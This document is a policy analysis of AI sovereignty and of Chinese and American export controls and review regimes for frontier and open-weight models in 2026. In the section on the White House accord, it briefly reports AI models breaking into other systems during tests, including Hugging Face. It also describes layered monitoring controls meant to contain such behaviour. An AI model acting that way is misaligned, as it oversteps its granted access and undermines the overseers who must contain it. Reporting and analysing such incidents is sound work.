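| UAE | A close partnership with the United States, a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus and its own Falcon models | American chips and export conditions |
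| European Union | A target of €200 billion in investment, including four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips and expensive energy |
| India | Models for Indian languages, such as Sarvam, and their use in health and education | Foreign chips and capital |
| Japan | Domestic models and computing power as a fallback for selected uses | International supply chains |

The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get American chips. Yet in September 2025 it released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. K2-Think would keep working even if Alibaba stopped publishing weights, but the UAE's planned AI campus will need American chips for years.

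The European plan is large by the standards of most governments, but even five sites would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the some 550,000 in SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. The CNAS index concludes that countries building data centres to get away from American cloud companies mostly come to depend on the US for something else, usually the chips.

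India is more interested in using AI widely than in having the most powerful model. It can choose models for how well they handle Indian languages, and an open-weight model a few months old may do that well. But its AI sovereignty is also partial, since one of its new supercomputers relies on American chips and money from the UAE.

Japan and the UAE together account for more than two-thirds of the investment that governments in the index have disclosed. Even so, Japan only wants a fallback in case its foreign suppliers fail, not a replacement for them. This is probably the most realistic approach for other rich countries, because a fallback only has to be good enough to keep essential services running.

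### What Washington and Beijing offer

The United States and China both want other countries to build on their technology. President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It encourages groups of American companies to sell complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with government support. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. Japan was among the first members, and the UAE and India joined in early 2026.

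A complete package appeals to a country that lacks engineers, because the seller handles most of the difficult work. It also ties the country to American suppliers at every layer. Woodward and Rogoyski say buyers should ask for enforceable guarantees of continued access, advance consultation before any restriction, and the right to buy a fallback. Without these terms, the package would not protect a buyer from another order like the one in June.

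*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance from a workshop held five days after the shutdown, doubts that Washington can make this offer convincing. Many countries do not see the United States as a reliable long-term partner, and its development and export banks are hard to use for AI deals. The memo suggests that Washington could promise access to frontier models in return for commitments on safety. But this would work best with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A small, poor country has little to offer, and even a strong one may be able to threaten to cut off supply only once before its partner finds another source.

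China's offer relies more on open models and diplomacy. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping promised to cooperate with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo by one country. It adds that observers see the new organisation as a rival to American-led efforts.

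A country can keep a Chinese open-weight model without trusting China's future promises, whereas access to a closed American model depends on the supplier continuing to provide it. The United States has the advantage in chips, because Huawei makes far too few to supply the world as Nvidia does. Many governments would therefore like to run Chinese weights on American chips, as the UAE did with K2-Think. Washington may allow this in some cases, but it can attach conditions to the chips, as its limits on the UAE's dealings with China show.

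Some countries would prefer a third option. The Stanford memo describes a possible coalition of middle powers that would agree on standards and buy together, using open models and a variety of hardware. But each member would have to turn down a better private deal with Washington, and the memo warns that the United States might offer such deals to prevent the coalition from forming.

### Owning a model or changing suppliers

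In the World Economic Forum article, Hrant Kostanyan argues that open models differ from closed ones as owning differs from renting. He also compares open weights to roads and power grids, on which anyone can build. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an American company that develops open models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He wants countries to invest in their own open-weight models, partly because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

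The Centre for Future Generations takes the opposite view, arguing that adopting Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The House committees go further and describe open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy, quoting researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". A country that has fitted its software, tests and staff training to Qwen would have some trouble switching to another model. The committees estimate that replacing a model can take months.

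The comparison with ownership fits best when the work changes slowly and an ageing model can still do it. A land registry that sorts documents with Kimi K3 can carry on for years with little dependence on Moonshot, the model's developer, if it has the weights, spare hardware and people who understand the system. It can also move to another open model that suits it better, as Sunbird AI in Uganda did when it switched from Qwen to Gemma.

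The substitution argument is stronger when a country needs each new version soon after it appears. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model can handle much of cyber defence, including sorting alerts and reviewing code, but they call this a minimum that falls short of attackers with better models. A cyber agency that must keep pace with those attackers needs each new Moonshot model. The argument also applies to a ministry that uses a Chinese model through someone else's servers or has no staff who could replace it.

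Relying on Moonshot for new weights is still less dangerous than relying on a closed American model. If Moonshot stops publishing weights, the agency's model gradually falls behind and the agency has months to find another, whereas a US government order can cut off access to a closed model in an afternoon.

A country can reduce both risks by using both kinds of model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight fallback that runs inside the country. They also want governments to practise switching to the fallback regularly, because a ministry that has never done so cannot know whether it has enough chips or whether its staff can get the model working.

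## How is Beijing tightening its control over Chinese models?

Since 16 October 2026, Chinese companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer the technology behind the most advanced models abroad, and a draft rule would require licences. The government still encourages companies to publish their models, and under the draft, open-weight releases would get a licence almost automatically. Foreigners could also still use Chinese models through apps and APIs. The draft is stricter about sales of technology, private transfers of weights, and know-how for chips and large computing clusters.

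### Official support for openness

The State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 supports open-source AI communities and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised to cooperate with developing countries on AI, which is easier when they can download models for free. Four days later, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called Kimi K3 a new step for Chinese AI.

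The praise continued after the October announcement. On 21 November, People's Daily celebrated the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's full weights and quoted an industry ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese open models. It also said companies that release open models can still earn money from cloud inference, agent platforms and fine-tuning.

### The consultations of June and July 2026

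While state newspapers were praising Kimi K3, officials were discussing whether to limit foreign access to China's most capable models. The commerce ministry held talks on this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over about a month, according to TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, which summarises a Reuters report. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones. They followed the American order that cut off Anthropic's strongest models in June.

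Officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of proprietary AI as a national security crime, and limiting who could invest in Chinese AI companies. Reuters' sources said officials had made no decisions and had no timetable, and that any limits might apply only to future models. A panel of Chinese legal scholars had suggested a three-level scheme: a simple filing for basic tools, a security review for stronger models, and a ban on foreign use of the most sensitive ones.

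The October draft was much milder towards open-weight models than these ideas. The announcement contains neither the criminal penalties nor the limits on investors. Companies may have helped to soften the draft. According to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, two lawyers who took part in the discussions said the ministries kept adjusting the AI entries over several months and took up many of the companies' concerns.

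### Start-ups, staff and investors

Beijing had already shown it would stop a foreign company from buying a promising AI start-up. Manus became famous in spring 2025 for an agent that could carry out long tasks on its own. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore, and in December Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

Several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it would be independent again. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗, 荣 (2026) argues that the case did much to turn Beijing's concerns about AI exports into formal rules.

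Manus had moved from China to Singapore before Meta made its offer, so a start-up cannot count on escaping Chinese control by making the same move. A research institute at Fudan University criticised Manus for "bathing-style" expansion abroad, meaning that it had tried to wash off its Chinese origins before selling itself to an American buyer.

New State Council rules on outbound investment followed on 1 July 2026. As 荣 explains, they govern what companies do with their people and shares, while the export catalogue defines which technologies the state wants to protect. A start-up that tried to repeat Manus's move would therefore have to comply with both.

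Less is known about the controls on individual researchers and investors. TNW writes that China has stopped AI researchers from travelling and influenced who can invest in its start-ups, but does not say how many people or companies this affects. Limits on foreign investors would probably matter more to small companies than to leading ones. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from the Chinese companies Tencent and CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*).

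### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. The commerce ministry explained in July 2025 that companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export any other technology without a licence, but have to register the contract.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26.

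The annex describes each technology, often with numerical limits. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) and 荣 went through the AI entries, which include these:

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data", or that meet one of three tests |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |
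| Hacking | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | – | Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced packaging, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in China's Data Security Law and covers information related to national security or the foundations of the economy. "Important data" is the category below it. A model trained on either kind would be subject to the controls regardless of its size.

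The limits for agents are unusually detailed. An agent technology would need a licence, for example, if it could break a job into at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of the steps. It would also need one if it could coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose among at least 200 tools, with similar reliability requirements. A company could measure all of these, but the results would depend heavily on the tasks it chose. The same agent might complete 95 per cent of the steps in booking a trip but only half of those in repairing a large program.

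Although the catalogue is only a draft, one duty applied from the day of the announcement. Until the final version takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies if they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling a patent
- license technology held in China for use abroad
- come under the control of a foreign owner
- fall into any other case that the ministry specifies by notice.

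The company has to name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. It must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, and exports already under way are covered too. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not tell companies to wait for approval. But the ministry learns what is about to leave the country, and it can broaden the registration requirement without a new law.

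### The three tests for large models

Under the draft, a large model is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability has reached "a globally leading level" (达到全球领先水平), which a note defines as the top ten worldwide on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

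The size test is the easiest to apply. The draft does not name any models, but Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, lists Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models above 2 trillion parameters, and 荣 adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

The computation test will probably catch few Chinese models that escape the other two. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter and token, a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active parameters would reach the limit only after

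10^26 / (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 170 trillion. V4 Pro's training run came to only about a tenth of the limit. Post-training adds to the total, but a lab short of chips is likely to reach 2 trillion parameters first. The American AI Diffusion Rule used the same threshold, but for companies with far more computing power.

Whether the ranking test applies to a model depends on how its competitors perform. If the ministry used the Artificial Analysis index, the test would have applied to Kimi K3 in July, when it ranked third, but to no Chinese model in early December, when the best ranked twelfth. The controls would therefore loosen whenever Chinese labs fell behind, which makes more sense for protecting a lead than for preventing harm.

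A company would also have to know its model's rank before exporting it, but public evaluations usually come after a launch. Moonshot's practice of selling API access first and publishing the weights later would help, because outsiders can test the model in between. But leaderboards rank models differently, and a company near the limit would need to know which ones the ministry regards as mainstream. Yuyuan Tantian reports that companies are already asking for clearer guidance on how to apply the rules.

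### What companies could still do freely

The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained on the day of the announcement that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The answer depends on how a company makes its model available:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls on large models |
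| Lightweight version running on a user's device | Outside the controls on large models |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Licence, granted automatically |
| Deployment on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Other local deployment abroad, such as on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |

The ministry does not regard a foreign customer's use of an API as an export of the model, because the weights stay with the Chinese company. In June, the US government took the opposite view of Anthropic's service. Beijing gives up little control by not restricting API access, since it could still order a company to drop a foreign customer, whereas it cannot recall published weights.

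The spokesperson promised a procedure for new open-weight releases that would "basically" let companies export a model as soon as they had reported it. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gave this point the same prominence as the restriction on models above 2 trillion parameters. Companies would still need a licence, even if approval were automatic, so the ministry would know about each major release before it happened. It could also later require a full review by changing how it handles applications. The promise does not cover prohibited technologies. If officials classified a model as malicious-code technology, its developer could not publish it at all.

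The draft controls would favor members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the body Xi promoted in July, although the government describes the controls as neutral between countries. The draft promises easier exports to members for building up their AI abilities, sharing technology and developing common rules, so a country that relies on Chinese technology could gain from joining. Yuyuan Tantian's contrast between the controls and American rules that treat allies and rivals differently is therefore only partly right.

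### Kimi K3 and its successor

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 per cent above the size limit. But the controls do not apply to its weights, because Moonshot published them on 27 July and they were already in the public domain when the ministries issued the draft. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion parameters but might have met the ranking test, is also exempt because anyone can already download it. ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model above the size limit, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers, though not to sell API access from China.

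The release of Kimi K3 would not put a successor's new weights in the public domain. If Moonshot trained a model with 3 trillion parameters, using no core or important data, it could sell API access to foreigners immediately. While the temporary rules apply, it would have to register before publishing the weights. The announcement does not mention open-weight releases among the cases for registration, but a public licence allows people abroad to use the technology, and the first companies to register did so partly for open releases. Once the final catalogue took effect, Moonshot would need an automatic licence instead.

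Under the draft, a developer could publish a model's weights more easily than it could share them privately with one foreign partner. If Moonshot wanted to give its weights to an American cloud company before publishing them, it would need an ordinary licence, which would take longer and which the ministry could refuse.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more post-training, is one such successor. Moonshot launched it a week after the announcement and published its weights about two weeks later. Moonshot had published K3's weights 11 days after launch, so the new duty cannot have delayed the K3.1 Pro weights by much.

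### The first registrations and the close of comments

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within a week of the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Stan translates the post as saying that the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and her headline says they were "cleared". A closer translation is that they completed the formalities and then went ahead with open-source release and overseas licensing. The difference matters because registration gives the ministry information but not the veto it would have under an approval system.

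MiniMax confirmed in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, Token Runner reports. On the same day it published the weights of M3.1 Flash, which has 428 billion parameters, about a fifth of the size limit. If M3.1 Flash was one of the registered models, MiniMax either thought another test applied or registered it as a precaution. Companies often register more than they need to when they have to judge for themselves whether a rule covers them.

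The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. They set no date for the final catalogue, and the registration duty continues until it takes effect. Soon after comments closed, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights, and Z.ai gave no date for releasing the weights of GLM-5.4. The timing is only weak evidence that the draft made the companies cautious, because the draft offers automatic licences for releasing such weights. Alibaba also has an ordinary business reason to keep its flagship closed, since customers then have to pay for its API.

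### Why is Beijing doing this?

The ministry's spokesperson called the changes routine trade management aimed at no country in particular, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). The government had already revised the catalogue in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, and other large economies control technology exports too. Yuyuan Tantian adds that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026. If so, they may have started before the American order of 12 June, and the Manus case is at least as likely a cause. But the scale of this revision is hardly routine. The 2025 revision added one technology, changed one and removed three, whereas this one would add 40 and came with a registration duty that took effect the same day.

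Fear of misuse explains some of the entries well. The spokesperson warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and the draft would ban exports of that technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing. However, a government that was mainly afraid of misuse would not promise automatic licences for publishing the weights of its strongest models, because attackers could download them too. Officials could reply that openness also helps defenders, and Yuyuan Tantian argues that published weights let researchers around the world test models and build safety tools cheaply. Even so, the draft would restrict a private sale to one foreign company more than a public release.

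A desire to guard China's advantage explains more of the draft. The draft covers chip design, packaging and large clusters, where Chinese companies have knowledge that a rival could buy but not download, and its solar entries protect an industry that China leads. The ranking test measures competitive position directly. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said that updating the catalogue would keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. The leniency towards open weights counts against this explanation only if the weights are the main thing Beijing wants to protect. A company that publishes a model keeps its engineers, its training methods and much of its data, all of which Meta would have gained by buying Manus.

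The evidence that Beijing wrote the controls to bargain with Washington is weaker. China and the United States had set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September, so Beijing could use some leverage when the draft came out. It had gained leverage this way before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to the same catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan that the new draft could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies. But none of this shows that Beijing has offered to relax the controls in return for anything, and Chinese companies and investors had given it other reasons to write them. It seems more likely that Beijing could use the controls to bargain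 than that it wrote them for that purpose. The ministry can change the thresholds, and a licence that is automatic this year could require a full review the next time Washington restricts chips.

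## How is Washington tightening its control over American and Chinese models?

Since October, Chinese developers have been legally required to register some exports of AI technology. American developers have no comparable duty, but in the second half of 2026 the US government set up a voluntary system for reviewing and auditing their models. Federal law restricts Chinese open-weight models mainly in defence and intelligence work. In July senators, start-ups and chipmakers argued over whether to restrict these models further, but Washington had not done so by mid-October.

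### Government review before release

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the government's testing centre, examine their new models before the public could use them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

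The order binds agencies but not developers, and Trump specified that this part of it does not authorise a compulsory licence to release a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form". But the government kept its powers under other laws, and ten days after the order the commerce secretary used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. After that directive, any developer considering refusing a review knew that the government could restrict a model it distrusted.

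On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the framework on time. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not disclose what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to ask for details.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that companies can submit closed models for review, and that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell which models officials have reviewed or what a model must do to pass. The three labs that edited the draft do know the rules.

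The framework also does nothing about Chinese labs, which have no reason to want Washington's approval. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese companies. The benefit is probably small as long as the review is optional and lasts a month at most. It would be larger if officials regularly asked American labs to wait, as they reportedly did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

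### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of any kind. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a developer of frontier models should have four layers of control:

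- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor that checks them too
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord fills a gap in the June order, which deals with models about to be released. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a release review would not have caught them. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly complain that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how companies deploy and contain their models. The accord also covers training, and its signatories promised that their models would not break into other systems "in unintended ways". Three of the signatories had already had such incidents. Anthropic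 alone had reported four, according to Mascellino.

No law backs these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text leaves open whether the steps could later become law. It has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), which leaves little room to define a good control or a competent auditor. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

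The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, because the companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January, in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

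An auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that nobody set a date for the auditors to finish, and each company hires its own. Still, the dates let outsiders check whether a company has kept its word by seeing if it has named an auditor by January.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Whom it binds | Whom or what it misses |
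|---|---|---|---|
| May | Early testing by CAISI | Nobody by law; companies agreed to it | Developers that have not agreed |
| 2 June | Executive order on review before release | Federal agencies | Developers that don't volunteer |
| 3 August | Framework for reviewing closed models | Nobody | Open models after release, Chinese labs |
| 29 September | White House accord | Nobody by law | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese labs |
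| 3 December | Dates for teams, auditors and standards | Nobody by law | The same companies, and the date when audits must end |

### The government as a customer

The government also influences developers by buying from them, and it wants to buy quickly. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and set up a board to remove whatever slowed AI down, according to Lawfare. Congress has asked for more care. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to a LawAI commentary.

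The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models showed that the Pentagon also depends on its suppliers. The government had every legal advantage over Anthropic that Farrell and Newman describe, including jurisdiction over its offices, staff and servers. It could punish the company, but that did not guarantee access to its models on the terms the government wanted. By blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon also gave up some of the best models on the market.

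The Pentagon's dependence is milder than a foreign ministry's because other American labs sell comparable models, so it can replace one supplier fairly quickly. It would have more trouble if those labs all insisted on the same limits. Congress may settle part of the argument, since drafts of the next defence act include provisions on autonomous weapons and buying AI.

Civilian cyber defence relies on the same few companies. In the June order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Commerce Department's directive then took the two strongest of these models away from American defenders for at least two weeks.

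China's armed forces have less of this problem with DeepSeek, because its weights are public. American forces are not allowed to use DeepSeek, so they would need an American open-weight model of similar strength to get the same freedom. The Pentagon therefore has its own stake in the debate over open weights.

### The July fight over Chinese open weights

Washington planned to act against Chinese developers before Kimi K3 appeared. By mid-June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Companies need a licence to supply American technology to the foreign organisations on this list. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

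Pressure grew after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. In the security newsletter article *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese firms to protect investment in American labs. Officials also considered an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, an idea Axios traces to 2025. Lawfare reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table".

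Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to the commerce secretary on 30 July, worried that American companies were coming to rely on Chinese models (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). The Pentagon already banned DeepSeek for itself and its contractors. Cotton wanted to extend such bans to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government, which he thought would also create demand for American alternatives. He recommended that the government support open American models too.

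Six days earlier, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had published a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights make AI cheaper, avoid tying customers to one supplier and let many people look for flaws. They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they wrote that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft.

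The statement never mentions China, which probably made it easier to sign. Google and OpenAI both signed it. Each publishes some open weights of its own, which a broad rule could have covered, so they could dislike such a rule without wanting Kimi K3 on the American market. Anthropic did not sign, but that does not prove it wanted a ban.

Nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to Trump and other officials through the new Little Tech Association, urging the government not to ban Chinese open models, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*, which cites Politico. The signatories, who included the investor Y Combinator, warned that a ban would cripple the next generation of American start-ups and asked for targeted safeguards instead.

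### What Washington has decided

Uren's forecast had not come true by mid-October. The government had added no Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, suggested that the labs' own defences against distillation could make government action less urgent.

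Congress put the firmest federal ban in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, before the July debate. The AGORA database of AI laws lists it as enacted, under the title *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The ban covers AI from DeepSeek and from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek. According to the law firm Freshfields, it applies to defence contractors and also covers successor models and companies in which High Flyer indirectly holds 20 per cent. Tech Policy Press reports that the same act bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek. Other federal agencies have blocked DeepSeek on their own initiative, according to Cotton's letter, and several states keep it off government devices.

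Two proposals would go further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would bar the whole federal government from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would require the Pentagon to ban models from at least ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Neither proposal was law when CTB with Zhou Zhou described them.

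### What a ban could reach

In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Both answers depend on which activity the law forbids.

| What the law forbids | Whom it could reach | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchase and use | Agencies, contractors and their software suppliers | All private use |
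| Government use of modified copies | Sellers that know and disclose what they built on | Copies whose origin nobody discloses |
| Hosting | American clouds and download sites | Foreign hosts and copies already made |
| Private downloading and use | Companies with lawyers and auditors | Individuals, and anyone willing to hide it |
| Dealing with the developer | Exports, payments and contracts | Most use of free weights already published |

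Limits on *government purchase* are the easiest to enforce, because the government can refuse to pay. The China FIREWALL Act would also affect private companies that never sell a model. For example, a firm whose accounting program runs on Qwen would have to replace Qwen to keep its federal customers, and it might not want to maintain a separate version for them.

A ban is harder to enforce on *modified copies*. The Senate draft covers models "substantially derived" from a banned one through fine-tuning, merging, distillation or quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. Nvidia, America's most valuable chip supplier, publishes a quantised version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which the draft would apparently bar the Pentagon from using. An inspector with both sets of weights could probably recognise a quantised copy, because its weights stay close to the original's. Comparing weights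 would not reveal distillation, since the new model has different weights and may have a different design. If the seller offers its model only as a service, the inspector has no weights to compare. The Pentagon would mostly have to rely on sellers to tell the truth, under threat of losing their contracts.

A wider ban would have the most effect if it targeted hosting. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that people get dangerous open models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can reach all of these companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

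A hosting ban would work better against large models than small ones. Few American customers have the hardware to run Kimi K3 themselves, so most would lose access if cloud providers stopped hosting it. Someone who runs a small Qwen model on a laptop would hardly be affected. The ban would therefore limit access to the strongest models but miss much of the ordinary use, since most downloads are of small models.

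A liability rule is a softer version of the same idea. A host could keep offering Kimi K3 if it guaranteed the model's security and paid for any breach. No host can guarantee the security of a model it did not train, so cautious hosts would probably drop it.

A ban on private downloading would be nearly impossible to enforce. Copies of Kimi K3 and V4 Pro are already on machines around the world, and programs written with their help carry no trace of them. A ban would still change how large companies behave, because their lawyers would insist on compliance, but it would fail to stop others, including the criminals it was meant to stop.

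*Listing the developer* is less effective against open weights than it is reputed to be. The Entity List restricts what others supply to a company, and an American who downloads published weights supplies nothing. Treasury sanctions could also stop payments, which would hurt a host that shares its revenue with Moonshot. But a firm using DeepSeek's weights under the MIT licence pays DeepSeek nothing, and lawyers could dispute whether it was doing business with the company. Many firms would still stop using the models out of caution.

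### The case for limits

The risk of hidden flaws is the best argument for keeping Chinese models out of government. Booz Allen's trials suggested that some Chinese models write weaker code for American agencies. An agency can afford other suppliers, and it doesn't need proof that the weakness is deliberate to choose one. The same evidence gives a bakery very little reason to avoid using a Chinese model for its website.

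In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) also worries about users who strip the safeguards from open models. A ban on American hosts would make this somewhat harder for people in the United States, but not for attackers elsewhere.

An essay in Just Security argues that the country whose models developers worldwide build on will earn the commercial returns and gain lasting influence over security and standards. This may well be right, but it is an odd reason for a domestic ban. A Ugandan developer choosing between Qwen and Gemma is not subject to American law and will take whichever works better. More American open models, which Cotton, Hedlin and the companies behind the joint statement all want, would do more for American influence than a ban.

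Menlo Ventures' survey of American companies gives a rough ceiling for lost revenue. Open models handled 19 per cent of the companies' tokens, and closed ones 81 per cent at $0.70 per million. Suppose that Chinese models had 89 per cent of the open tokens, as they did of the spending, and that all this work moved to closed models at the same $0.70. The closed developers' revenue would rise by

(0.89 × 0.19 × 0.70) / (0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 21 per cent.

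The real gain would be much smaller, because many customers would switch to American open models or drop jobs that weren't worth five times the price. But even a few per cent of a market this size would be a lot of money.

### The case against a ban

That money would come from customers. A ban would first hit companies like Lindy, which had switched from Claude to DeepSeek to save money, and American labs would face less pressure to cut prices.

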